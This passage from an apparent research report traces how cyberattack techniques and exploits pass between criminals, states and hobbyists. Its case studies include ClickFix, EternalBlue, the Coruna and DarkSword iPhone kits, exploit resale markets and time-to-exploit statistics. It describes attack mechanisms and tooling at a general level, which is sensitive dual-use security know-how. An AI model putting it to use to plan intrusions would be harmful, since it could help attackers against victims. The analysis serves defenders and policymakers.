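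As with double extortion, a broader definition changes the date. By September 2020, people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a propaganda organisation close to the state, had used AI-generated portraits for the invented editors of a fake news site. The portraits didn't impersonate real people, but counting them would shorten the lag to 33 months.

### ClickFix

ClickFix tricks people into infecting their own computers. A web page or attachment shows a fake error message with a button to fix it. The button silently copies a command, and the instructions tell the user to paste it into a Windows tool that runs commands, usually PowerShell. The command then downloads malware. The attack is hard for security software to stop because the user starts the program and there may be no suspicious file to scan.

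Proofpoint, which filters email for large organisations, saw its first campaign on 1 March 2024, according to its paper *From Clipboard to Compromise*. A criminal group that Proofpoint calls TA571, which distributes malware for paying customers, sent more than 100,000 messages to thousands of organisations. The attachment looked like a Microsoft Word page and displayed a message that an extension was missing. In early April a second set of criminals began showing similar warnings on hacked websites. By late May TA571 was using the same wording as those websites, telling victims to "install the root certificate".

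State groups took up the trick that autumn. Proofpoint's *Around the World in 90 Days* records four of them:

- On 17 October 2024 the Russian group APT28 used a fake "I'm not a robot" test against Ukrainian targets.
- On 13 and 14 November an Iranian group emailed a fake Microsoft security update to at least 39 organisations, mostly in the Middle East.
- On 9 December a suspected Russian group sent ten messages to two organisations connected with an arms manufacturer.
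- In January and February 2025 a North Korean group approached people at fewer than five think tanks, in one case posing as a Japanese diplomat.

The lag from the first criminal campaign to the first state one was therefore 230 days, or about seven and a half months. Both dates are uncertain. *Russian Cyber Operations*, a report from Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, links the October attack to APT28 with only medium confidence. If that link is wrong, the Iranian campaign was the first state one and the lag was 257 days. Security Boulevard's *Huntress, Microsoft Detail the Continued Popularity, Evolution of ClickFix Attacks* (2026) says ClickFix emerged in late 2023, which would make the lag closer to a year.

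State groups mostly experimented with ClickFix at first. Proofpoint saw each group use it in a single campaign or wave and then return to its usual methods, until the North Koreans tried a modified version in April 2025. Criminals used ClickFix far more. It was among the most common ways into a network in 2025, and the security company ESET detected it 108% more often in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

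Criminals were arguably not the first users. In April 2023, almost 11 months before TA571's campaign, APT28 sent Ukrainian officials emails with the subject "Windows Update" that appeared to come from their own system administrators. The emails contained illustrated instructions for opening a command line and running a PowerShell command, which showed a fake update while it collected information about the computer (Paganini, 2023, *Russia-linked APT28 uses fake Windows Update instructions to target Ukraine govt bodies*).

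Proofpoint counts the Iranian campaign of November 2024 as ClickFix, and if that is right, the Russian emails of 2023 should count too. The Russian emails lacked the fake error and the button that copies the command, but the Iranian campaign seems to have lacked them as well, since its victims copied a command from the body of an email. Comparing defences, as MITRE does, leads to the same conclusion. In 2023, CERT-UA advised stopping ordinary users from launching PowerShell, which would also have blocked the pasted commands of March 2024.

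By this broader definition, a state used the trick before criminals did, but there is no sign that TA571 learned it from the Russian emails. The trick drew little notice until the criminals' version became popular and state groups wanted to try it.

### Why states did not lead

The table uses the narrow definition of each technique and the earliest well-documented dates.

| Technique | First known hostile use | Next attacker class | Lag |
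|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Criminal, December 1989 | State, by May 2017 | 27 years 5 months |
| Double extortion | Criminals, November 2019 | State, November 2020 | 12 months |
| SQL injection | Probably criminals, by September 2004 | State, by summer 2016 (possibly November 2009) | Almost 12 years (possibly 5) |
| Deepfakes | Hobbyist, late 2017 | Criminals, March 2019 (voice only); probably a state, March 2022 | 15 months; 51 months |
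| ClickFix | Criminals, March 2024 | State, October 2024 | 7½ months |

None of these techniques depends on a secret, which is probably the most important difference from zero-day attacks, where states and spyware vendors lead. TA571 used its trick against thousands of organisations in one campaign and was still using it three months later. The trick relied on people's willingness to follow instructions, so Microsoft could not fix it with a patch. SQL injection is easy to prevent, but each website's owner has to do so separately, and many never did.

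The attacker also sees quickly whether these techniques work, by whether a victim pays or a face swap looks right. Rivals can see the results too, because gangs name their victims and hobbyists post their videos. Outsiders can learn much less from espionage, since a successful operation stays hidden.

These techniques were cheap enough for people without a government budget to use first. The AIDS disk is a partial exception, because someone had to buy and post at least 10,000 disks. By 2013, criminals could instead deliver ransomware through computers they had already infected. Hobbyists could afford to make deepfakes once graphics cards sold for video games could train the models.

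Motive may matter as much as cost. States could have written ransomware in the 1990s but had little use for ransom money. The first face-swap videos offered sexual entertainment and attention on Reddit, which intelligence services were unlikely to invest in. States adopted techniques when they suited their own aims, such as embarrassing Israeli companies. Proofpoint notes that borrowing from criminals also makes an operation harder to attribute.

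A state can be first even when these conditions hold, as with APT28's emails of April 2023, which were cheap, needed no secret flaw and produced an immediate result. Cl0p's zero-day campaigns are also an exception, because criminals led there with a method that depended on secrecy.

### How the choice of cases limits the conclusion

All five cases were included because someone outside government was thought to have used the technique first. They show that new attacks don't always start with states, but not how often they start elsewhere. Adding the Mirai botnet or the communities that share jailbreaks wouldn't solve this problem. Estimating how often others lead would require a list of techniques compiled without regard to who used them first.

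Elovici and Rokach's sample comes closer. They picked phishing, SQL injection, botnets, distributed denial of service and advanced persistent threats because each had a distinctive name that they could search for in publications. Only the last, meaning long, well-resourced campaigns against chosen targets, is mainly the work of governments. Phishing got its name in the 1990s from people who stole America Online accounts, and the first distributed denial-of-service attack in their study used about 200 hijacked computers to flood a machine at the University of Minnesota in 1999. But the sample is small, and it favours criminal techniques over those that spies use rarely, because an attack usually gets a well-known name when many people have suffered it.

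Maurer argues that only a handful of states had set up organisations for attacking computers before 2010, when the discovery of Stuxnet alerted most of the others. Criminals and hobbyists had few state competitors when the AIDS disk went out or when Rain Forest Puppy wrote his article. States have many more hackers now, so counting old cases may overstate how often outsiders will be first in future.

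Criminals also carry out far more of the attacks that investigators see. In Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), at least 52% of incidents with a known motive were for financial gain and 4% were purely for espionage. Even if spies and criminals were equally inventive, investigators would see the criminals' new techniques sooner. This bias is small for ransomware, because every victim learns of the attack. It is largest for SQL injection, where undiscovered use by a state before 2004 would not be surprising.

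## How does a technique pass from one kind of attacker to another?

Anyone who received a ClickFix email could copy the trick from it. A secret exploit is harder to copy, because copying it takes either the code or enough knowledge to rebuild it. Buchanan, who expanded the argument in the journal *Survival* in 2016, similarly distinguishes capabilities from tactics. A capability is a working tool, such as the Internet Explorer exploit that went into exploit kits after the Department of Labor break-in. A tactic is a way of operating that others can learn by watching. Buchanan's main example is persistence, or keeping a foothold that defenders can't easily remove. States achieved it by planting many programs on many machines, or by hiding code in the firmware beneath the operating system. Some criminals later followed, often with cruder methods.

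Buchanan concludes that a government whose own country depends on computers should prefer operations that others can't easily copy. Some operations are hard to copy because they need the help of a telephone company, agents on the ground or a physical test site, as Stuxnet probably did. A typical exploit needs none of these, so others can copy it more easily. Buchanan cites a finding that attackers target a flaw five times as often once it is public, and Bilge and Dumitras found increases of up to 100,000 times.

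This account mainly covers attackers who copy an operation after its discovery. Attackers can also steal or buy a tool, get it in a ready-made package, or find the same flaw themselves.

### Leaks: EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. It let an attacker who could reach a computer over a network run code on it without a password, and the victim didn't have to click anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it for more than five years, the Washington Post reported in May 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, began releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016 and published EternalBlue in April 2017.

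| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix | −31 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 24 April to 2 May | Criminals begin using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers | 10 to 18 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 74 |

The cryptocurrency miners, whose program Proofpoint named Adylkuzz, attracted little attention because their victims noticed only slow computers. WannaCry, the North Korean worm, made the leak famous. Its developers already had ransomware that spread with stolen passwords, and adding EternalBlue let it move from one computer to the next by itself. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts. The developers seem to have been much less skilled at extortion. They gave most victims the same three bitcoin addresses, so they couldn't easily tell who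 had paid, and they collected only about $140,000.

The US and British governments attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. The attackers planted it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company, it spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it took from computers' memory. The passwords let it reach machines that already had Microsoft's fix for the exploits. It displayed a ransom note, but payment could not restore the files. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

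The leak gave attackers complete, working code and a program for running it. Someone with modest skills could use them to attack a single computer, but building a worm took a competent programmer. In May 2017 researchers added a version of EternalBlue to Metasploit, a free attack toolkit, which made it even easier to use.

A tool's owner can limit the harm of a leak by telling the software's maker about the flaw early. The Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Users therefore had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya, but many didn't install it.

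### Resale: Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, arranged in five complete chains. It works on versions of the iPhone's operating system released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) documents three users in 2025, and Help Net Security's *Coruna* adds the months for the last two:

- In February a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor used part of the kit in highly targeted operations.
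- In July a suspected Russian espionage group, UNC6353, used it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers. The sites attacked only selected iPhone users in one area.
- In December UNC6691, a Chinese group seeking money, used it on a large set of fake finance and gambling websites. These attacked visitors with vulnerable iPhones wherever they were.

Criminals were first seen using Coruna ten months after the vendor's customer was. The true lag may be longer, because someone could have been using Coruna well before February 2025. The developers probably finished this version around the end of 2023, since its code checks for the iPhone software and Apple processors that were new then.

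Coruna was already out of date when Google first saw it. In February 2025, the vendor's customer used it to exploit a browser flaw that Apple had fixed 13 months earlier. An old kit is of little use to a spy who wants one particular minister's messages, because it fails if the minister has updated the phone. But thieves can wait for website visitors who haven't updated, so the kit may be worth more to criminals than to its original owners.

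The Russian group used the same code as the vendor's customer. The Chinese group added a program that searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and stole from 18 cryptocurrency apps. The program's log messages were in Chinese, and some looked AI-written. Google learned the name Coruna from a test version of the kit that the group put online with the developers' internal names still in it. A buyer evidently must be able to run websites, attract victims and write or obtain a program that steals, but doesn't need to understand how the exploits defeat an iPhone's defences.

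### Who made Coruna, and who sold it?

Google documents the users of Coruna and the code their attacks had in common. It says it is unclear how the kit passed between them, but that the pattern suggests a market in "second hand" exploits. The security company Lookout (2026), which worked with Google on DarkSword, another iPhone kit, says the two kits prove that such a market exists. Resale is the most likely explanation, but nobody has published a record of a Coruna sale, and theft would also explain why different attackers had the same code.

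Claims about Coruna's American origin come from other sources. iVerify, a phone-security company, sees similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the American contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of Coruna.

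The most detailed technical evidence links Coruna to an earlier spying campaign, but not to a country. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) compares it with Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company discovered in 2023 on phones connected to its office Wi-Fi. Kaspersky found that one of Coruna's five kernel exploits, which take over the core of the operating system, was an updated version of the Triangulation code, and that the other four were built on the same framework. The company is confident that one author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Coruna and Triangulation also exploit two of the same flaws, but that alone would prove little, because the flaws' details are public and other researchers have written exploits for them.

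A criminal case shows one way exploits may have passed from Trenchant to Russia. Peter Williams, the company's former general manager, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams took eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. His employer put its loss at $35 million. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

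These facts don't prove that Williams sold Coruna to the broker, who passed it to Russian spies, and that the spies or the broker then sold it to Chinese criminals. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention Coruna, and ClearanceJobs (2026) notes that it remains unclear which tools Williams sold. This sequence also doesn't explain how the surveillance vendor's customer, the earliest user that Google saw, got the kit.

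### What the market sells

Williams's contracts with the broker included regular payments for follow-on support. An exploit often stops working when the phone maker changes something, so a buyer without expert staff may need the seller's continuing help.

DeSombre and colleagues list five things that companies in this market supply: exploits, malware, the servers and software that control it, management of operations, and training. A customer who buys all five needs little skill beyond choosing targets. Training can have longer-lasting effects than an exploit because trainees can build new tools. In Project Raven, the United Arab Emirates recruited former US intelligence operatives for surveillance work that the Emirati company DarkMatter later took on.

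Criminals have a cheaper market of their own. Access brokers break into companies and sell the logins, often for a few thousand dollars or less, to gangs that then steal data or install ransomware. The buyer gets access to one victim's network without having to learn the technique the broker used.

Governments have several ways to slow these sales. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026. DeSombre and colleagues propose "know your vendor" laws, which would require companies to identify their suppliers and customers before selling to a government. They also suggest technical limits, such as restricting a tool to certain countries. A buyer who obtains the source code could remove such a limit, so it would work best where the vendor keeps the exploit on its own servers. These measures would not necessarily stop a trusted manager from selling in secret, as Williams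 did for years.

### From sale to leak: DarkSword

DarkSword is a newer attack that chains six iPhone flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several attackers used it from November 2025 onward. One group attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, used DarkSword in Turkey and Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was using it in Ukraine by December.

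Google's analysts think these users all started from the same code and adapted it themselves, with varying competence. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim and chose the right one for each phone. The group targeting Saudi Arabia added an exploit for one version of the iPhone software, but a mistake in its code sent that exploit to phones running other versions. Google considers it possible that the mistake came from an early update the group received, and that DarkSword's developers later corrected it. The Russian group left a comment in the code suggesting that it didn't know whether one line was necessary.

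Google published its findings on 18 March 2026. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that within a week a newer version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Criminals could now get it without finding a seller. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told CyberScoop that people were probably already using it around the world.

*Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reported that by November, criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of the spyware infections iVerify detected. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans. People who scan their phones may be more worried than average, and a scanner probably finds two well-studied kits more easily than a vendor's newest spyware. The 75% is therefore better evidence that criminals now use these kits widely than that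 their infections outnumber governments' three to one.

### Learning from an attack: Stuxnet's shortcut flaw

Stuxnet spread on USB sticks to reach computers that had no internet connection. It exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts, the small files that open a program or folder. To draw the icon for certain shortcuts, Windows loaded a second file and ran the code in it. An attacker could put a malicious file and a shortcut to it on a USB stick, and the code would run as soon as someone opened the folder containing the shortcut.

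A Belarusian antivirus company found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, and on 16 July Microsoft confirmed the Windows shortcut flaw it exploited. Within days researchers had published a working exploit for Metasploit. On 22 July ESET reported two unrelated malicious programs using the flaw, 11 days before Microsoft released a fix on 2 August. A moderately skilled programmer who knew that a shortcut could make Windows run a file could reproduce the effect without Stuxnet's code. The worm's code for damaging centrifuges was useless to the copiers because it targeted one type of industrial plant.

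Most exploits are harder to reconstruct. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group, Buckeye, had used a version of an NSA backdoor by March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published it. Symantec thought it most likely that the group had captured traffic from an NSA attack and built its own version from it, which would take an expert team. Theft from the NSA could also explain it.

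Attackers can slow this kind of copying by showing their exploits to as few people as possible. Coruna stops if a phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's most restrictive security setting, or if the visitor is browsing privately. PARS Defense's encryption makes captured traffic much less useful. When defenders expose an attack, the details that help victims can also help copiers. Some of the web addresses spreading Coruna still worked after Google listed them, and Kaspersky used those to download and decrypt every component of the kit, as others with the same skill could have done.

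### Packaged tools

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The testers' tools package techniques that an attacker would otherwise have to program separately. Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, collects exploits that a user can select, point at a target and run. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, is mainly for use after a break-in. Its Beacon program runs on a victim's computer, where it executes the attacker's commands and helps the attacker move to other machines.

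Criminals use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, and both ransomware gangs and Russia's foreign intelligence service have used it in major attacks. Using such a tool still requires some knowledge of networks, but attackers can get that from manuals. In August 2021 a disgruntled associate of the Conti ransomware gang published its training manual, which included step-by-step instructions for Cobalt Strike. Developers now also publish AI attack frameworks, which could carry out some of the steps that such manuals teach.

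Exploit kits do the same job for break-ins through the browser. They check each visitor's device and launch the exploit chain that fits it (Roshan and Stein, *MoldyRoost*, 2026). Blackhole, the leading kit of the early 2010s, cost about $1,500 a year.

The criminal operation MoldyRoost shows how far this division of labour can go. It uses iPhone kits written by others and contributes the advertising. It used more than 480 web domains for its adverts between May and November 2026 and had targets in over 47 countries. One of its programs reads a phone's software version and chooses among Coruna, DarkSword and two other kits. Another records which advertising channel brought in each stolen cryptocurrency wallet. The leaked copy of its code lacked one of the kits and the exploit for the newest iPhone software, so the operation may not be able to attack every version on its list.

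Attackers can also buy web traffic. Pogorelec describes how a business called DeadTag acquired expired domains that thousands of websites still loaded code from. DeadTag redirected some of those sites' visitors and sold the traffic. One buyer used it to spread both DarkSword and Coruna.

Packaged attack tools depend on people who maintain them, so the police and the tools' legitimate sellers can sometimes limit their use. Russian police arrested the author of the Blackhole exploit kit in October 2013. Updates stopped and use of the kit soon declined, though its customers could switch to rival kits. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, the company that sells Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order against servers running pirated copies. Fortra said two years later that the number of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80%, but Recorded Future (2026) still listed Beacon, Cobalt Strike's implant, among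 the tools most often associated with attackers' activity after a break-in. Metasploit is harder to restrict because anyone can legally download it for free.

### Independent rediscovery

Two attackers can also find the same flaw independently. In 2014 an engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed, a two-year-old flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other.

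The shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited may be another example. Symantec found that a variant of Zlob, a criminal program, had exploited it in November 2008, some 20 months before Microsoft confirmed it. So the criminals who copied the exploit in July 2010 were not the first criminals to use the flaw. Zlob's makers may have found it themselves or bought it from someone who also sold to a government.

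The best-known estimate of how often different people independently find the same flaw comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phone software and other programs. They estimated a much higher rate, with 15% to 20% of flaws found independently at least twice within a year.

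The difference matters for an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret. At a constant annual rediscovery rate *r*, the chance that someone else has found the flaw after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. Over five years, roughly as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue, RAND's rate gives a 25% chance, while the higher rates give 56% to 67%.

Neither sample matches an intelligence agency's stockpile. The RAND exploits came from specialists who looked for flaws that others would miss, and the researchers could count only public rediscoveries. They would have missed another agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret, so 5.7% is probably too low. *Taking Stock* relied on flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward. Many people were searching the same programs at once and probably found the easy flaws most often, so 15% to 20% is probably too high for stockpiled flaws. Both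 estimates also predate AI tools that search for flaws. People who run similar models on the same software will probably find many of the same flaws, which would raise the rediscovery rate.

In rediscovery, a second attacker finds the same flaw independently. Nothing passes between the two attackers, so sanctions, arrests and secrecy can't stop it. The second attacker needs as much skill as the first, unless better tools have made the search easier in the meantime. An agency that knows of a flaw can prevent others from using it only by telling the software's maker, but then the agency's own exploit also stops working as users install the fix.

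## How fast do others follow, and is the delay shrinking?

In the best-documented cases, other attackers began using a flaw within days of it becoming public, and criminals were doing so within a week. The delay in these cases was about the same in 2021 as in 2025. The most quoted statistic on the subject measures something other than this delay, though it seems to show a dramatic acceleration.

### Mandiant's falling average

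Mandiant calculates the average time-to-exploit for flaws that attackers are known to have used. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
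| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Time-to-exploit records only the first known exploitation of each flaw, so it does not show whether attackers now copy each other faster. The average is the same whether a second gang follows after a week or a year.

The average also combines zero-days, which have negative times, with flaws that attackers exploited only after the fix. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws a year, always hitting zero-days 60 days before the fix and the others 28 days after it. If *s* is the share of zero-days, the average in days is

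28(1 − *s*) − 60*s* = 28 − 88*s*

Raising the number of zero-days from 20 to 40 lowers the average from 10.4 days to −7.2 days, even though attackers exploit patched flaws no sooner.

The actual share of zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. This rise probably explains only part of the fall from 32 days to 5. In the invented example above, a rise of eight percentage points lowers the average by seven days. To explain all 27 days, the average times for zero-days and other flaws would have to differ by about 340 days. That is unlikely, because Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that attackers had exploited nearly all the other flaws within six months of the fix. The rest of the fall could come from faster exploitation of fixed flaws, longer secret use of zero-days, or a few extreme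 cases.

Leaving out zero-days shows more clearly how quickly attackers respond to a fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a Mandiant analysis from 2020 in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In the 2023 data, exploitation was most likely to begin within a month. The first attackers to exploit a fixed flaw have therefore probably become quicker, though the two samples contain only 25 and 41 flaws.

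The Zero Day Clock, a regularly updated dataset of exploited flaws, shows an even steeper decline. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the dataset's median time from disclosure to first exploitation fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Part of this decline is an artefact, because attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018, while a flaw from January 2026 can't yet have a delay of 771 days. The medians for recent years can only rise as attackers exploit more of those flaws.

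The dates behind such figures are often unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a dated fix for only 590. Nearly two-thirds of their exploitation dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after attacks began. One data source had also recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Mandiant can draw on its own investigations, but its analysts also warn that the date of first exploitation is often missing, or known only to the month or quarter.

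### Four flaws that attracted a crowd

Following individual flaws from one group to the next shows more about copying than any of these averages.

**Exchange (ProxyLogon), 2021.** Microsoft Exchange is an email server that many organisations run themselves. ProxyLogon was the main flaw in a set that let a stranger take over a server and read its mail. The security company Volexity traced the attacks back to 3 January 2021. Microsoft blamed the attacks on a Chinese state group it calls Hafnium, and released a fix on 2 March.

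ESET found an espionage group other than Hafnium using the flaws on 28 February, and four more before the fix came out. These five groups can't have learned the attack from the fix, and Microsoft investigated whether details had leaked from the security companies it briefs in advance. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency followed on 5 March, and ransomware called DearCry appeared on 9 March. By 10 March, ESET had counted at least ten groups, all but one of them spies.

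**SharePoint (ToolShell), 2025.** SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated the ToolShell attack at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July, but attackers found a way round it. Microsoft later traced attempted attacks back to 7 July. It named two Chinese state groups and a third group, based in China, that was installing ransomware by 18 July. It has not said which group was first.

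Microsoft began releasing a complete fix for ToolShell on 20 July. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant saw at least two groups use ToolShell before that fix and three more after it. Mandiant classes the group behind the ransomware as financially motivated.

React2Shell was a flaw in React, a widely used set of components for building websites. It let a stranger run code on the servers of some websites built with React with a single request. The developers announced the flaw and released the fix together on 3 December 2025, and there is no known earlier attack.

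Within hours, Amazon saw several groups linked to the Chinese state trying to exploit the flaw. Many attackers used broken code from the internet. One spent 52 minutes sending 116 requests, apparently correcting the exploit as it went. A working exploit was public by the next day, and from 5 December Google saw criminals using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners.

**PHP2Shell, October 2026.** Details of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, leaked before the fix came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first request resembling an exploit reached a network of decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which draws on sensors at 771 organisations,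 counted 17 internet addresses making attempts before the flaws had entries in the public catalogue, and 1,187 by the night of 25 October.

Most of these attempts probably failed. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On 28 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). The same day, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws and that 24 firewalls had been compromised.

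| | First known use or attempt | Second group | Criminals | Criminals' arrival relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Chinese state group, 3 January 2021 | 56 days later | 61 days later | 3 days after |
| SharePoint | Group based in China, 7 July 2025 | Within 13 days | Within 11 days | At least 2 days before the complete fix |
| React2Shell | Chinese state-linked groups, 3 December 2025 | Within hours | 2 days later | 2 days after |
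| PHP2Shell | Unknown, 17 October 2026 | Unknown | None publicly identified by 28 October | – |

The delay between the first attack and criminals' use of the same flaws fell from 61 days for Exchange to two for React2Shell. The main difference was how long the first attackers had the flaw to themselves. For 58 of the 61 days, the Exchange flaws had no fix and only spies are known to have used them. Once a fix was out, criminals took three days for Exchange in 2021 and two for React2Shell in 2025. Criminals were already moving quickly in 2010, when some unrelated to Stuxnet were using its shortcut flaw within six days of Microsoft confirming it.

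These flaws are well known because so many attackers exploited them so quickly. Followers usually take longer, and most flaws never attract any.

### What happens to the number of attacks

Bilge and Dumitras found that the zero-day attacks in their data had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before the flaws were publicly disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting each flaw by a factor of 183 to 85,000. More attacks don't necessarily mean more attackers, because one criminal with an exploit kit can attack thousands of people. The growth in malicious files is better evidence of copying, but criminals also produce many versions of the same file to evade antivirus software.

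A later study, *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024), tracked how quickly security firms published the internet addresses and domain names linked to attacks on six flaws from 2023. It compared the process to an epidemic, with a slow start, a surge and a long decline, but that pattern fits only some of the flaws. For three of the six, more than two-thirds of the addresses and names appeared in the first batch, so there was no slow start. The clearest surge was for MOVEit, where the share of addresses and names published rose from 44% to 98% in five days. Cl0p was behind the main MOVEit campaign, so investigators may have been finding more of one gang's servers rather than more attackers joining in.

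PHP2Shell didn't follow the epidemic pattern either, at least at first. After the initial rush, CrowdSec saw a steady rate of about 130 new addresses a day from Friday to Sunday, which it attributed to no public exploit yet working reliably on a standard PHP installation.

How soon attackers use a flaw seems to depend more on how easy it is to exploit than on how much publicity it gets. Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the release of exploit code and the start of attacks. Help Net Security compares two flaws from 2023. A flaw in a payments add-on for the website software WordPress was simple to exploit, and attackers automated the attack soon after an exploit became available. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software received immediate attention and had public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to corrupt the device's memory while getting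 past several layers of protection.

Chinese espionage groups may be an exception, because they seem to share exploits directly. Charrier and colleagues say that only the best-resourced groups once had zero-days, and that those groups kept them to themselves. More groups now exploit the same flaws soon after disclosure. Google's analysts infer that Chinese operators have become faster at both writing exploits and passing them on, but they give no figures. The Exchange case shows that at least some groups were already sharing exploits, or getting them from a common source, in early 2021.

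### Why techniques take longer to spread

Exploits for known flaws can spread in hours or weeks, but techniques have usually taken months or years to reach another class of attacker. ClickFix took seven and a half months to pass from criminals to states, double extortion took a year, and ransomware took 27 years.

One reason is that followers have to use an exploit before too many people install the fix, whereas a trick such as ClickFix will probably still work next year. An exploit for an email server is also useful to almost any attacker, since spies can read the mail and criminals can install ransomware. But a technique may be useful to only one class of attacker, as ransomware was to criminals for decades.

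The delays for techniques and exploits are not strictly comparable, however, because those for techniques run from first hostile use, while the shortest ones for exploits run from publication. A technique can also spread quickly among attackers who want the same thing, as double extortion did among ransomware gangs.

Criminals can sometimes avoid the delay by buying access from someone who already knows the technique. In Mandiant's data, the median time between a break-in and the transfer of access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in.

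### How long defenders take

Defenders usually have days or weeks to respond to a flaw, but may need years to develop products against a new class of attack. For each of their five threats, Elovici and Rokach compared the year of the first report with the years of the first scientific paper and the first patent application.

| Threat | First report | First scientific paper | First patent application |
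|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1987 | 1988 | 2004 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998 | 2004 |
| Botnets | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 |
| Distributed denial of service | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
| Advanced persistent threats | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 |

They conclude that researchers usually take about a year and industry one to six years. They estimate that users go two to three years without effective protection, assuming a product appears at least a year after the patent application.

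The table doesn't quite support those numbers. The shortest delay before a patent is two years and the longest is 17, for phishing. The paper elsewhere dates phishing to 1996, which would still leave a delay of eight years. Patents are also a doubtful measure of protection. A programmer could prevent SQL injection in 1998 by writing the website's queries properly, without buying anything, and a patent application doesn't show that the eventual product worked. The study is better evidence that commercial defences lagged behind the first reports than of exactly how long users went unprotected.

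For individual flaws, delays occur both before and after the release of a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an estimate that a zero-day remains unfixed for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack, and for 34 days on average. The fix then has to reach people's machines. Many organisations are slower than Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, which typically takes seven days to offer a Windows fix to 90% of a customer's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

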